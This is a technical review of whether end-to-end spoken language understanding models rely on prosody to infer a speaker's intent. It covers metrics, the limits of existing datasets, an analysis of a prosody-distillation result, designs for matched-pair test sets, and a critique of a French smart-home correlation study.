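# Testing whether end-to-end spoken language understanding models use prosody to infer intent

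## What an end-to-end speech model does, and what "using prosody" can mean

Spoken language understanding is the task of turning recorded speech into a machine-readable account of what the speaker wants, as voice assistants and smart homes must do. The usual design is a pipeline in which a speech recogniser turns the sound into text and a second model works out the request from that text alone. An end-to-end model goes from sound to request in one trained network. Because that network receives the recording itself, it could respond to prosody, meaning the pitch, loudness, timing and pausing of speech as distinct from its words. Experiments are needed to show whether a particular model does so, and "using prosody" can mean several different things that an experiment might find.

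### One command through two systems

Desot, Portet and Vacher (2022), in *End-to-End Spoken Language Understanding*, built both a pipeline and an end-to-end system for French smart-home commands. In their pipeline, a recogniser transcribes a command such as "Allume la lumière" ("turn on the light"), and a second module generates an intent and concepts from the words. An intent is the type of request, here *set_device*. A concept, which many papers call a slot, is a labelled piece of the request. This command has two: an action with the value "turn on" and a device with the value "light". The second module receives only the words, so its input is the same whether the speaker sounded hesitant or impatient.

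Their end-to-end model writes a transcript with the request marked up inside it:

`@ ^allume^ }la lumière} @`

The carets enclose an action, the braces enclose a device, and the at signs stand for the *set_device* intent. The output still contains text, but no second module processes it, because the network that receives the sound also places these symbols.

Haghani, Narayanan and colleagues (2018), in *From Audio to Semantics*, put the difference in symbols. Write X for the acoustic features, W for the transcript and S for the semantics, that is, the intent and its details. The pipeline then assumes

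P(S, W | X) = P(S | W) · P(W | X).

The first factor on the right does not contain X, so the sound adds no information about the semantics once the transcript is known. A direct model instead estimates P(S | X), without a transcript. A joint model falls between the two. It writes the transcript and the semantics in one output, and its first factor is P(S | W, X). The French model is close to a joint model. Its marks can depend on both the sound and the characters it has already written, so it can use pitch but can also easily do without it.

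Pitch can also affect the decision stage of a plain pipeline, but only through the words. For example, an unusual voice may cause the recogniser to output the wrong ones. Engineers can add a separate path for prosody that bypasses the recogniser. *Architectural Considerations for Conversational Systems*, an account of the German Verbmobil/INTARC translation system, describes a modular design with a separate prosody component that recognised accents 78% of the time, phrase boundaries 81% and sentence mood 85%.

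### What goes in, and how researchers score what comes out

Studies in this literature describe prosody mostly with three measurements. Fundamental frequency, or F0, is the rate in hertz at which the vocal folds vibrate, which listeners hear as pitch. Intensity is the energy of the sound, which listeners hear as loudness. Duration is the length of a sound, word or pause.

Most end-to-end models receive filter-bank features, which record the sound's energy in each of a set of frequency bands, rather than an explicit F0 value. Haghani and colleagues used 80 bands on a logarithmic scale, computed over a 25-millisecond window that moved forward 10 milliseconds at a time, so a one-second command becomes roughly a hundred columns of 80 numbers. Intensity and timing are easy to recover from this grid. F0 is represented less directly, in the spacing of the energy peaks that a vibrating voice produces,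 and the network has to learn to extract it. The French pipeline's recogniser used a more compressed input, 13 mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) per frame, which describe the broad outline of the spectrum and blur much of that fine spacing. Comparing the two French systems therefore partly means comparing their inputs.

For the output there are three scores. Word error rate is the number of missing, extra and wrong words in a transcript, divided by the number of words in the reference. Concept error rate applies the same sum to concepts. "Allume la lumière" has two reference concepts, so a system that finds the action and misses the device scores 1/2, or 50%. If it also invents a location, the score is 2/2, or 100%. Desot and colleagues ignore the order of the concepts, since "device, action" carries the same information as "action, device". (They abbreviate the measure to CER,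 which elsewhere means character error rate.)

The concept error rate can be lower than the word error rate. In an example from the same study, the reference is "la lumière doit être allumée" ("the light must be turned on") and the system outputs "allume le soir" ("turn on in the evening"). None of the five reference words appears in the output, so the word error rate is 100%, but the system marks the action correctly and the concept error rate is 50%. *SLU for Voice Command in Smart Home* (2019), an earlier paper by the same team, found that end-to-end results were similar to the pipeline's despite a higher word error rate.

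Intents usually get an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the system's predictions that are right) with recall (the share of true cases that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose ten utterances are requests for a phone call, and the system labels eight utterances as call requests, six of them correctly. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.6, and F1 is about 0.67.

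### Where the question came from

The idea that prosody might help machines understand speech is much older than end-to-end models. Shriberg, Stolcke and colleagues raised it in *Can Prosody Aid the Automatic Classification of Dialog Acts in Conversational Speech?* (1998), and the related systems they reviewed modelled F0, energy and duration explicitly. *Prosody-Based Automatic Segmentation of Speech into Sentences and Topics* (2000) explains that this extra work is needed because converting speech to a plain stream of words loses the timing and pitch patterns. With hand-built features, researchers at least knew that the classifier received F0.

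End-to-end networks removed the hand-built features, and for a while researchers assumed that the networks would use prosody without them. *Speech Model Pre-training for End-to-End Spoken Language Understanding* (Lugosch, Ravanelli and colleagues, 2019) lists among the advantages of the approach that it "enables harnessing aspects of the utterance" missing from the transcript, such as prosody. Its experiments, however, concern pre-training, small training sets and unfamiliar wordings. The paper also reports that a model that has met "bedroom" and "washroom" in training, but never "bathroom", takes "bathroom" for "bedroom" because the two sound alike. This error shows that acoustic information affects the model's answer, but it doesn't involve prosody.

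*Towards end-to-end spoken language understanding* (Serdyuk, Wang and colleagues, 2018), the most important citation here, contains no experiment showing that an end-to-end model uses prosody to classify intents. Desot and colleagues cite it as showing this, and give distinguishing questions from imperatives as their example. The paper does not mention prosody or pitch, and its input was filter-bank features, not the MFCCs that the French study attributes to it.

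Serdyuk and colleagues tested whether a network could classify spoken commands from audio at all. They used about 320 hours of virtual-reality commands from more than a thousand speakers, covering five domains ("music", "weather" and so on) and 35 intents. On clean speech, the audio model chose the right intent 74.1% of the time, compared with 80.9% for a text model given recognised words and 84.0% for one given human transcripts. With added noise and reverberation, accuracy was 64.9% from audio and 72.0% from recognised words. The audio model was far smaller (0.4 million parameters against 15.5 million), so its lower accuracy is not evidence against a role for prosody either. They also plotted saliency maps, which show where small changes to the input would most affect the output. The maps highlighted "what's the weather", "play" and "spotify". These words identify the domain, so a model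 with no sensitivity to intonation could produce the same maps.

In some of this early work prosody could not have mattered much even in principle. Haghani and colleagues generated their intent labels by running a grammar over the human transcripts, which makes each label a function of the words. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, offers a quantity that makes the point general. For a recording A, a recogniser's transcript T and a correct label Y, the acoustic surplus is

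ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y),

where I(A; Y) is the mutual information between the recording and the label, roughly how much knowing the one reduces uncertainty about the other. If the surplus is near zero, the transcript already holds nearly everything the task needs. A positive surplus is harder to interpret than it looks, because T is what the recogniser *produced*. When the recogniser mishears a word, the recording still holds information about that word, and the surplus rises with no prosody involved. An end-to-end model can beat a pipeline for exactly this reason.

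Desot and colleagues asked whether their model uses prosody to infer intents and concepts, which earlier papers had mostly assumed. They concluded that it does, based on correlations and on results from speech with its pitch variation removed. How far their conclusion holds depends on which of four claims they are making.

### Four claims

**(a) The output changes when the pitch changes.** If a model omits the device from its output after the F0 of a recording of "Allume la lumière" is raised by a third, claim (a) is true of that model. This is the weakest of the four claims because it is also true of a system that breaks down on unfamiliar voices or reacts to flaws introduced by the editing software. The results would support only (a) if they showed no pattern, with words, concepts and intents all getting worse whichever way the pitch moved.

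**(b) Pitch helps the model recognise the words.** This is clearest in tonal languages, where changing a syllable's pitch can change the word. Citing earlier work, *The Tonogenesis Continuum in Tibetan* (2025) reports that flattening, which resynthesises speech at one constant F0, badly damages speech recognition in fully tonal languages but barely affects it in non-tonal ones. French is non-tonal, so flattening French commands should cause little loss through poorer word recognition.

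English speech recognition may still benefit from pitch in training. Sasu and Schluter (2025), in *Pitch Accent Detection improves Pretrained Automatic Speech Recognition*, fine-tuned a recogniser on one hour of speech, with and without a second task of detecting pitch accents, the pitch movements that make a word stand out. Adding the second task lowered the word error rate on the LibriSpeech test set from 6.0% to 4.3%. But they changed only the training and did not alter the test recordings. A second task can improve a network in ways that do not depend on pitch at test time, so the result makes (b) plausible for English but does not establish it.

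The results would support only (b) if flattening raised the word error rate, concept errors occurred only in utterances with word errors, and the damage disappeared once the model had the correct words.

**(c) Pitch accents help the model find the words that carry concepts.** This idea comes from *Exploring the Correlation of Pitch Accents and Semantic Slots* (Stehwien and Vu, 2016). They ran an automatic accent detector over ATIS, a collection of spoken travel queries, and found that most words with a concept label also carry a pitch accent. Their poster gives the example "I'd LIKE to book a FLIGHT from SEATTLE to MUNICH", with accented words in capitals. The two city names have concept labels, but "like" and "flight" are accented and have no label.

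A model may or may not use this fact about speech. It may not need to, because most accents can be predicted from the words alone. Nielsen, Steedman and Goldwater (2020), in *The role of context in neural pitch accent detection in English*, found that guessing an accent on every content word (roughly the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) is right 82.2% of the time on American radio news. Their neural detector reached 88.7%. Concepts are also mostly content words, so a text-only model can predict fairly well where the accents would fall.

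Researchers can build (c) into a model. Rajaa (2023), in *Improving End-to-End SLU performance with Prosodic Attention and Distillation*, made pitch and energy alone determine how much weight each moment of the recording received. Accuracy on SLURP, a set of home-assistant requests, rose from 68.1% to 68.9%. The weights were also lower on unvoiced stretches, so some of this small gain may come from skipping silence.

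For a model nobody designed that way, the French output format helps because it shows words and marks separately. Suppose that after flattening, the model writes `@ ^allume^ la lumière @`. The words and the intent are right, and only the braces around the device are missing. If this happened consistently, it would favour (c) over (b) and (d). An even better test would be to move the accent from "lumière" to "allume" and see whether the errors move with it.

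**(d) Prosody decides between intents that the same words allow.** Most people mean this when they say that a machine understands *how* something was said. Rajaa's example is "I have to go now", which can be a statement or a surprised question depending on the delivery. The French label set could include such a pair. "La fenêtre est ouverte" with a falling voice reports that the window is open and calls for no action, but with a rising voice it asks whether the window is open, which would be a *check_device* request. Pauses can also change the meaning. *Revisiting the Boundary between ASR and NLU* (2021) gives the example "no... don't stop", whose meaning depends largely on the pause, and notes that no academic benchmark then contained examples of intonation changing the output of the language-understanding stage. Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hear2Act*, have since built a benchmark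 in which a hesitant "Okay, sounds good" means that the assistant should keep asking and a bright one means that it may stop.

To support (d), a model must give the correct intent for both utterances in a matched-content pair, which have the same words but different prosody and different correct intents, while producing the same transcript for both. A pipeline that passes only the words to its second module cannot do this, because that module receives identical input both times.

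If pitch is the cue, then (b), (c) and (d) each entail (a), but (a) entails none of them. A model can also satisfy (d) through pauses alone and show no sensitivity to F0, so a negative result from flattening F0 does not show that the model ignores prosody in general.

### Present, encoded, relied on

A second distinction cuts across all four claims. Prosody may be *present* in the recording: acoustic software can measure a rise at the end of "ouverte". It may be *encoded* in the model, which means that the rise can be read out of the network's internal states, typically by training a small classifier on them. And the model may *rely* on it. Reliance is a statement about what happens under a change. Write f(w, p) for the model's output on words w with prosody p. The model relies on the prosodic cue, for those words, if

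f(w, p) ≠ f(w, p′)

when p′ differs from p in that cue and everything else stays fixed. Holding everything else fixed is the difficult part in practice, since software that alters pitch tends to alter the sound in other ways as well.

Each step can fail separately. A cue that is present in the waveform may not survive the conversion to features. If it survives, the network may discard it in its early layers, or keep it but never use it. Billa found something close to the last case in two speech language models, which made little use of pitch and energy even though both were still readable in their late layers. *Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) treats prosody that a model represents but underuses as a distinct type of failure, separate from never perceiving it and from misinterpreting it.

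How much a model relies on prosody also depends on what other information is available. Chi, de Seyssel and Schluter (2025), in *The Role of Prosody in Spoken Question Answering*, separated the prosody of natural speech from its words and found that models could answer questions reasonably well from prosody alone. When the words were also available, the models relied mainly on them. A test on speech without intelligible words can therefore show that prosody is informative and that a model can learn from it, but not whether the same kind of model uses prosody when the words are intelligible, as in an ordinary "Allume la lumière".

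## Choosing speech in which prosody could change the intent

A test can show that prosody decides between intents, claim (d), only if the test speech includes sentences whose intent depends on prosody. If every sentence has only one possible intent, a model can score 100% without using pitch, loudness or timing, so a high score doesn't show that it uses them. Suitable recordings therefore have to be chosen before any are manipulated.

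### What prosody adds once the words are known

Write Y for the intent, W for the words actually spoken and P for the prosody. The quantity that matters is the conditional mutual information

I(Y; P | W) = H(Y | W) − H(Y | W, P).

H(Y | W) is the average uncertainty about the intent, in bits, for someone who knows the words, and H(Y | W, P) is the average uncertainty for someone who also knows the prosody. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. Because W is the true wording, misheard words cannot inflate this quantity as they can inflate Billa's acoustic surplus.

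Suppose that in 50 of 100 recordings, the speaker says "Allume la lumière" ("turn on the light") with falling pitch, and the intent is *set_device*. In the other 50, the speaker says "Est-ce que la lumière est allumée" ("is the light on") with rising pitch, and the intent is *check_device*. The words alone determine the intent, so H(Y | W) = 0 and I(Y; P | W) = 0. A classifier that received only the pitch would also get all 100 right. Pitch therefore carries one bit of information about the intent, but the words already provide that bit.

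Suppose that in 100 recordings of "La fenêtre est ouverte", the speaker uses falling pitch in 50 to state that the window is open and rising pitch in the other 50 to ask whether it is. Given only the words, the two intents are equally likely, so H(Y | W) = 1 bit. Pitch then determines the intent, so H(Y | W, P) = 0. Prosody therefore adds one bit of information, and no model that uses only the words can expect to exceed 50% accuracy.

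Real speech lies in between. If one question in ten ends with falling pitch and one statement in ten with rising pitch, H(Y | W, P) is about 0.47 and prosody adds 0.53 bits. Ambiguous sentences may also be rare. Suppose they make up a tenth of a test set, pitch is perfectly reliable, and the words settle the intent of the rest. Prosody then adds 0.1 bits on average, and a words-only model can reach 95% accuracy. Prosody can therefore raise accuracy by at most five points, a gain that ordinary recognition errors can easily hide.

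Much of the prosody in ordinary speech is redundant in this way. *Quantifying the redundancy between prosody and text* (2023) defines this redundancy as the mutual information between a word's prosody and the text containing the word. According to *The time scale of redundancy between prosody and linguistic context* (2025), the preceding three to eight words help predict a word's prosody. But these measures of redundancy don't take the speaker's intent into account.

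Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, estimated the part that is not redundant, and what it is about. They trained one set of classifiers to predict a label from the text of a sentence (using GPT-2, a language model) and another to predict it from the audio (using the speech models Whisper and wav2vec 2.0). They then took the difference

I(Y; A) − I(Y; T),

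where A is the audio and T the text, as an approximation to what prosody alone conveys. It came to 0.46 bits for emotion, 0.38 for whether the sentence is a question, and 0.20 for sarcasm.

The figure for questions is the most relevant to smart-home commands. The sentences came from podcasts, about half of them were questions, and Yadavalli and colleagues removed full stops, commas and question marks before training. The audio carried about 2.4 times as much information as the text about whether a sentence was a question, or roughly 0.65 bits against 0.27, out of a possible 1. So in spontaneous English, many questions can't be recognised from the words of a single sentence.

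The exact size of that share is less certain. Prosody's share might shrink with a stronger text model than GPT-2, which could infer more from the words, or with access to the surrounding conversation, which the classifiers never received. The difference also includes the effect of other useful cues in the audio, such as laughter.

### A dataset that the words solve

Researchers have tested many end-to-end models on Fluent Speech Commands, a collection of short home-assistant requests. Its 30,043 recordings contain only 248 different sentences, each recorded about 121 times on average (Bastianelli, Vanzo and colleagues, *SLURP*, 2020). The speakers were crowd workers who recited phrases supplied for each intent, according to *Multimodal Audio-textual Architecture for Robust Spoken Language Understanding* (2023).

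*Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic* (Choi, Pasad and colleagues, 2024) classified these commands using only word counts. Each utterance was turned into a bag of words, a list of how often each vocabulary word occurs in it. With the vocabulary "blue, sea, is, red", the utterance "blue sea is blue" becomes [2, 1, 1, 0]. The list discards word order as well as prosody. A decision tree, which classifies by a series of tests on these counts, reached 100% accuracy on the original test set and on a second split that keeps training and test speakers apart.

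Although the study was about whether speech models encode word meaning, it also shows that prosody cannot add information about intent in these two test sets. A rule based on words scored 100% on them, which would have been impossible if any sentence had carried two different intents, so H(Y | W) = 0. An end-to-end model's 99% accuracy on this dataset therefore doesn't show whether the model uses prosody.

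The decision tree does not even have to generalise. Arora, Ostapenko and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking End-to-End Evaluation of Decomposable Tasks*, found that every phrase in the original test set also occurs in the training set, and they built harder splits to prevent memorisation. Their Unseen split has one test set with new speakers and another with new phrases, both chosen to resemble the training data in other respects. For the speakers in the Challenge split, they looked for voices in which Google's recogniser substituted many words, while avoiding those with many dropped or inserted words, a sign of bad recordings. For the Challenge phrases, they minimised the single words and word pairs shared with the training phrases. They then tested models from Lugosch and colleagues, with and without pre-training on transcribed speech:

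| Test set | What is new | Accuracy, no pre-training | Accuracy, pre-trained, word and intent layers fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | speakers | 96.8% | 99.1% |
| Unseen | speakers | 92.0% | 94.2% |
| Unseen | phrases | 78.1% | 88.2% |
| Challenge | speakers | 87.2% | 92.3% |
| Challenge | phrases | 68.2% | 78.3% |

Models lose far more accuracy on new phrases than on new voices, but better word representations recover part of the loss. When Arora and colleagues trained the intent component on correct transcripts, representations from BERT, a language model pre-trained on text, raised its accuracy on the Challenge phrases by 12%.

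These splits test language understanding much better, but they are no better at testing the use of prosody, because an unfamiliar phrase still has only one intent. A words-only model may get that intent wrong because it hasn't learned the phrase. Its error rate can therefore be well above zero while I(Y; P | W) is exactly zero, and a gain from adding prosodic features on such a split could still come from better handling of the words.

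In *PROSODYLM*, Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with and without prosody values on Fluent Speech Commands. Their model is a version of the language model Llama 3.1 that receives a transcript followed by each word's prosody values (duration, energy, and the range, median and slope of its F0). After each command, they added "Based on what the user said, the object is" and checked whether the right answer was the most probable continuation among the candidates. They did the same for the action and the location. Accuracy averaged 89.80%, compared with 89.43% for a second copy of Llama trained on the same audiobooks without the prosody values.

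The difference is only 0.37 points because two much larger changes nearly cancelled out. With prosody, accuracy on the object rose from 86.26% to 93.62%, while accuracy on the location fell from 95.02% to 87.91%. The words determine both answers, so prosody cannot have supplied missing information, and something else about the training or the longer prompt must have caused the changes. The original Llama, with no audiobook training, averaged 91.10%. Qian and colleagues ran the comparison to check that prosody training had not harmed the model's handling of text, and it is adequate for that purpose. As evidence about prosody, it mostly shows that accuracy can rise or fall by seven points even when the words alone determine the answer.

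### The eight-point gain on SLURP

Bastianelli and colleagues' SLURP dataset is much more varied, with 17,181 sentences in 72,277 recordings. But the way they made it also rules out any independent role for prosody. Crowd workers first wrote requests in answer to prompts such as "How would you ask for the time?". The team then labelled the written requests before more than a hundred participants read them aloud from a tablet. Since the participants read from the text, their prosody could depend on the intent only through the words, so P and Y are independent given W, and I(Y; P | W) = 0.

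This makes Rajaa's main result, which comes from SLURP, rather surprising. A baseline built on Whisper's encoder, the part of the speech recogniser that processes sound, classified 68.07% of intents correctly. Adding six pitch and energy values at every time step brought this to 68.23%. A method called prosody distillation brought it to 76.26%. On STOP, a larger dataset, the same three systems scored 88.4%, 88.9% and 91.7%.

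Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Here the teacher first learns to predict intents from the pitch and energy values alone. The student receives ordinary audio and learns to predict the intent, while a second objective pulls its internal values towards the teacher's:

L = a · L_intent + b · [MSE(z_T, z_S) + MSE(α_T, α_S)].

L_intent is the usual classification error, and MSE is the mean squared difference. The z terms are the features that the teacher (T) and student (S) compute at each time step, and the α terms are the weights each model uses to combine its features across time steps. At test time Rajaa discards the teacher, so the student runs on the audio alone.

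Rajaa credits the gain to prosodic information. The evidence is that accuracy fell to 74.92% when the teacher had no pitch values and to 75.13% when it had no energy values. Both losses are small compared with the gain; without pitch, the model still kept 6.85 of its 8.19 points over the baseline. Pitch and energy overlap, so each might make up for the loss of the other. Removing both would have been informative, but the study did not test this. It did test a teacher that started untrained and learned alongside the student. Accuracy was 75.94%, almost the same as with a teacher trained beforehand.

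Even after distillation, the student scored well below what models can achieve from the words alone, so it also had plenty of room to improve without using prosody. In 2020 Bastianelli and colleagues reached 84.84% on SLURP from correct transcripts. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Fine-Tuning of Large Audio Language Models for Spoken Language Understanding*, reached 91.29% from correct transcripts and 88.13% from speech. The label sets and test recordings differ somewhat between the three studies, but the student's score is too far below the others for those differences to matter much.

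The teacher may have helped the student with those words. Its energy inputs include separate totals for the upper and lower frequency bands, which differ between an "s" and a vowel, so they carry some crude information about speech sounds. Because prosody in SLURP can predict the intent only through the wording, the teacher could at best have learned to associate intents with roughly how the sentences sound. The student did better when it matched the teacher at every time step (76.26%) than when it matched a single summary of the utterance (71.07%), which would fit both this explanation and Rajaa's.

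Alternatively, the second objective may help regardless of what the teacher knows. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization* (2019) reports that poorly trained teachers improve image classifiers. A teacher with 9.14% accuracy raised one student's accuracy by 1.16%. The proposed explanation is regularisation, meaning that the extra objective keeps the student from fitting its training data too closely. In *Random Teachers are Good Teachers* (2023), students developed useful features by imitating untrained teachers with random weights. Rajaa's eight-point gain is much bigger than the image results, so regularisation is only a possible explanation for it.

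One could test whether the gain comes from prosody or from the training method by removing only the teacher's prosodic content and keeping the rest of the procedure the same. The simplest way is to give the teacher random weights and never train it. A finer test would adapt a control from *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* (Sharon, Hacioglu and Stolcke, 2026), which shifts the prosodic values within each utterance by a random amount of time and wraps the end round to the beginning. The values keep their distribution and smoothness but no longer line up with the speech. If a student with a time-shifted teacher still scored about 76%, the gain would come from the training method. If it dropped back to about 68%, the student would need prosodic values that match the speech.

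The speech sounds in the energy values could still explain a drop, because the shift misaligns those too. Repeating the comparison with F0 as the teacher's only input would largely remove that problem. But even a clear result from F0 would show only that pitch helps a model learn or find words, as in claims (b) and (c), and no experiment on SLURP can support claim (d).

Results in the same paper may explain why adding prosodic values directly gained Rajaa so little. Rajaa found that the trained model gave the speech features five times as much weight as the prosodic ones, and concluded that it was ignoring prosody. Sharon and colleagues studied a different task, detecting when a telephone speaker has finished a turn. Prosodic values added 0.053 bits per time step to raw filter-bank features, but only 0.018 to the final layer of a speech recogniser's encoder. The latter figure fell to 0.004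 after they subtracted the gain that remained under the time shift. Whisper's encoder showed the same pattern. Rajaa's baseline may therefore have given the prosodic values little weight because its encoder already captured most of the same information.

### Building a test set

A **words-only baseline** is the highest score a model could reach on a set of recordings from the words alone. To calculate it, the tester groups the recordings by their exact wording, leaving out punctuation because a question mark would reveal the intent. The tester then counts the recordings in each group that have the group's most common intent, and adds up the counts. For example, suppose that in a set of 1,000 recordings, 980 have only one possible intent and 20 form ten pairs with the same words but different intents. The baseline is then 990 correct, or 99%. If the baseline is 100%, the set cannot test claim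 (d), however large it is.

The next step is to train a good text model on the correct transcripts, to see how close it gets to this ceiling in practice. If an end-to-end model only matches the text model, that result is not evidence that it uses prosody.

Tests of audio language models need one more baseline, a run without audio, because the models receive a written question along with the recording, and the question may give away the answer. Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, tested eight such models on three benchmarks. Without audio, the models kept 60–72% of their usual scores on average. One question gave away its answer by mentioning "the moo sound" when asking for the sound's source. Foo and colleagues left the audio out instead of substituting silence because earlier work had found that silence itself disturbs the models' answers. A test of prosody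 needs both this baseline and a run with the transcript, which Peng and Nuchged used as their baseline.

**People can label the intent with and without the audio.** One group reads the transcript and chooses an intent. A different group hears the recording and chooses from the same list, so that nobody remembers an earlier answer. The useful sentences are those on which the readers disagree and the listeners agree. Suppose that twenty people read "La fenêtre est ouverte" and ten choose "report" and ten "question". Twenty others hear the rising version and eighteen choose "question", and another twenty hear the falling version and eighteen choose "report". The readers' uncertainty is 1 bit and the listeners' is 0.47, so the prosody reduced uncertainty by about half a bit.

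This step can also expose a bad recording. If people cannot hear the difference, missing it does not show a fault in the model. Before testing any assistant, Liu and colleagues checked their synthetic voices with listeners, who recovered the intended meaning with 0.92 accuracy.

To make a matched-content pair, the same speaker should record both versions of a sentence in one session with one microphone. Otherwise, a difference in voice or room could identify the intent. *SEABED* (2026), a benchmark of Southeast Asian speech, takes this approach with Indonesian sentences that have two valid readings. The same speaker says a sentence once for each reading, and the model must identify both readings. The benchmark's questions may not quote the sentence, because that would reveal that the two utterances use the same words.

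Two kinds of pair suit a home assistant. The first contrasts a question with a statement, like the two versions of "La fenêtre est ouverte". The IViE corpus, which Peng and Nuchged used, already contains such recordings for English. The second contrasts sincere acceptance with hesitant acceptance, as in the "Okay, sounds good" of Liu and colleagues. A French assistant might offer to lower all the blinds, and the user might answer "D'accord, si tu veux" ("all right, if you like"). The assistant should go ahead if the user says this promptly, but ask again if the user says it slowly after a pause. A hesitant voice may differ from a confident one more in timing than in F0, so this pair can detect a model that responds to pauses but ignores pitch.

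Speakers sound more natural when they are given a situation than when they are told how to use their voice. "You feel a draught and want to know whether the window is open" is better than "raise your pitch at the end", which can lead them to exaggerate. They should still keep to the exact words, because an added "euh" or "hein ?" would reveal the intent without any prosody. Half the speakers should record the question first and half the statement, so that recording order does not reveal the intent.

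A pair should count as correct only when the model gets both recordings right. A model that ignores prosody will generally give the same answer for both, which gets 50% of the recordings right but none of the pairs. Random guessing between two intents gets 25% of the pairs right. With 40 independent pairs, guessing would get 16 or more right less than 3% of the time. If the model also outputs a transcript, testers should check that it is the same for both recordings.

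Speech like SLURP contains no cases in which prosody determines the intent, so a model trained only on such speech may fail on matched pairs because of its training rather than its design. Training the model on some pairs and testing it on others would show whether the design can learn to use prosody. All recordings of a given sentence must be in the same set. If the training set contained only the rising version of "La fenêtre est ouverte", the model could learn that those words mean a question and then misclassify the falling version in the test set, even if it could detect the difference in pitch.

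## Correlating errors with pitch and energy

Desot and colleagues had recordings of people talking in a smart home, but no matched-content pairs. They began by measuring the pitch and energy of each recording and checking whether recognition errors rose or fell with them. This method requires no new recordings or access to the model's internals, and it can reveal patterns worth testing. But errors can correlate with pitch even if the model doesn't use pitch, and a model that depends on pitch may show no correlation.

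### The recordings and the calculation

The test set, VocADom@A4H, contains about twelve hours of speech. Eleven participants each spent about an hour in a smart home, giving spoken commands during everyday activities in the kitchen, living room, bedroom and bathroom. Hidden experimenters responded to the commands, and others played visitors. In some recordings, a vacuum cleaner, fan, radio or television was on.

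Of the 6,747 utterances, 2,612 are commands and 4,135 are other talk. Most of the commands (2,178) are requests to change the state of a device. Another 284 are questions about a device's state, 114 are requests for a phone call, and 36 belong to the other four intents. Participants began each command with a keyword of their choice, such as "Minouche", so the words alone are normally enough to tell commands from other talk.

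For each utterance, Desot and colleagues used the phonetics program Praat to compute mean energy and mean F0. They computed F0 twice, once without limits and once keeping only values between 75 and 600 Hz, a range that covers both men's and women's voices. They then correlated these measurements with the word error rates of the pipeline's speech recogniser and of an end-to-end network that they had trained only to transcribe.

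Pearson's coefficient r measures how closely n pairs of values follow a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²].

Here xᵢ could be the mean F0 of utterance i and yᵢ its word error rate. The value runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Spearman's coefficient replaces each value with its rank, so a few extreme utterances matter less:

r_s = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)],

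where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of utterance i. This shortcut is exact only when there are no ties. Word error rates tie constantly, since every perfect transcript scores 0, so software normally applies Pearson's formula to the ranks instead. To test whether a coefficient differs from zero, one computes

t = r √[(n − 2) / (1 − r²)]

and compares it with a t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. (The study prints the formulas for r and t with small slips. These are the standard forms.)

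### Tiny but significant

For the 2,612 commands, the results were as follows.

| Measure | Recogniser | Pearson r | r² | Spearman r_s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch, unfiltered | pipeline | 0.23 | 5.3% | 0.10 |
| Pitch, unfiltered | end-to-end | 0.18 | 3.2% | 0.19 |
| F0, 75–600 Hz | pipeline | 0.09 | 0.8% | 0.06 |
| F0, 75–600 Hz | end-to-end | 0.06 | 0.4% | 0.08 |
| Energy | pipeline | 0.04 | 0.2% | 0.05 |
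| Energy | end-to-end | 0.04 | 0.2% | 0.06 |

The r² column gives the share of the variation in word error rate explained by a linear fit to pitch or energy. Even the largest r² leaves about 95% of the variation unexplained. For the end-to-end recogniser and F0 in the range of the human voice, the figure is 99.6%.

All twelve coefficients are nevertheless significant at the 5% level. With n = 2,612, the critical value of t is 1.96, and solving the formula above for r gives

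r = 1.96 / √(1.96² + 2,610) ≈ 0.038.

Any correlation above about 0.04 is therefore "significant" in a sample of this size, and on the full set of 6,747 utterances the threshold drops to 0.024. A small p-value is evidence only against a correlation of exactly zero, and only if the utterances are independent.

The signs of the correlations also fit poorly with the study's conclusion. The pitch correlations for commands are positive, so higher pitch went with more word errors, yet Desot and colleagues write of "indications that the higher pitch values improve the performance" of the end-to-end approach. The energy correlations depend on which utterances are included. Over the whole test set, the pipeline's recogniser made fewer errors on louder speech (r = −0.22), but for the commands alone the correlation was 0.04. Perhaps the conversation was both quieter than the commands and harder to transcribe,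 which would produce a negative correlation over the whole set even if loudness had no effect on errors within either kind of speech.

### Noise, sex and eleven speakers

Desot and colleagues point out that, without a filter, Praat's pitch values include high-pitched background noise as well as voices. A vacuum cleaner can therefore raise the measured pitch of an utterance while also drowning out some of its words. When they kept only values between 75 and 600 Hz, the correlation fell from 0.18 to 0.06 for the end-to-end recogniser and from 0.23 to 0.09 for the pipeline's. Most of the original association depended on values outside the range of the human voice. For the pipeline's recogniser, the unfiltered Spearman coefficient is also less than half the Pearson coefficient, as one would expect if a few very noisy recordings produced much of the correlation. The filter can't remove all of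 the noise's effects, because television noise includes voices, and people tend to speak louder and higher over a vacuum cleaner.

The remaining measure, mean F0, is a poor measure of intonation. A man's voice might average 120 Hz and a woman's 210 Hz, while the same person's lively and bored versions of a command might differ by an average of 20 Hz. *A new kid on the block* (2025), a study of pitch in conversational Taiwan Mandarin, found that speaker identity was the strongest predictor of pitch contours, and that women's contours were on average 0.39 log units higher than men's, or nearly 1.5 times as high if the logarithms are natural. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026), which analysed spoken commands, found that sex strongly predicted a speaker's mean pitch (p < 0.001) but not pitch variation (p = 0.64). Pitch variation would have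 been the better choice for the French study too.

Speaker sex may have shifted the two French correlations in opposite directions. The pipeline's recogniser had a higher word error rate for women (24.12%) than for men (22.25%). Because women have higher voices, this would make the correlation between its errors and F0 more positive. The end-to-end recogniser had a lower rate for women (44.00%) than for men (46.90%), which would make its correlation less positive. Within each sex, the correlation could therefore be somewhat stronger than 0.06 for the end-to-end recogniser and weaker than 0.09 for the pipeline's. The pooled coefficients aren't enough to work out the correlation within either sex.

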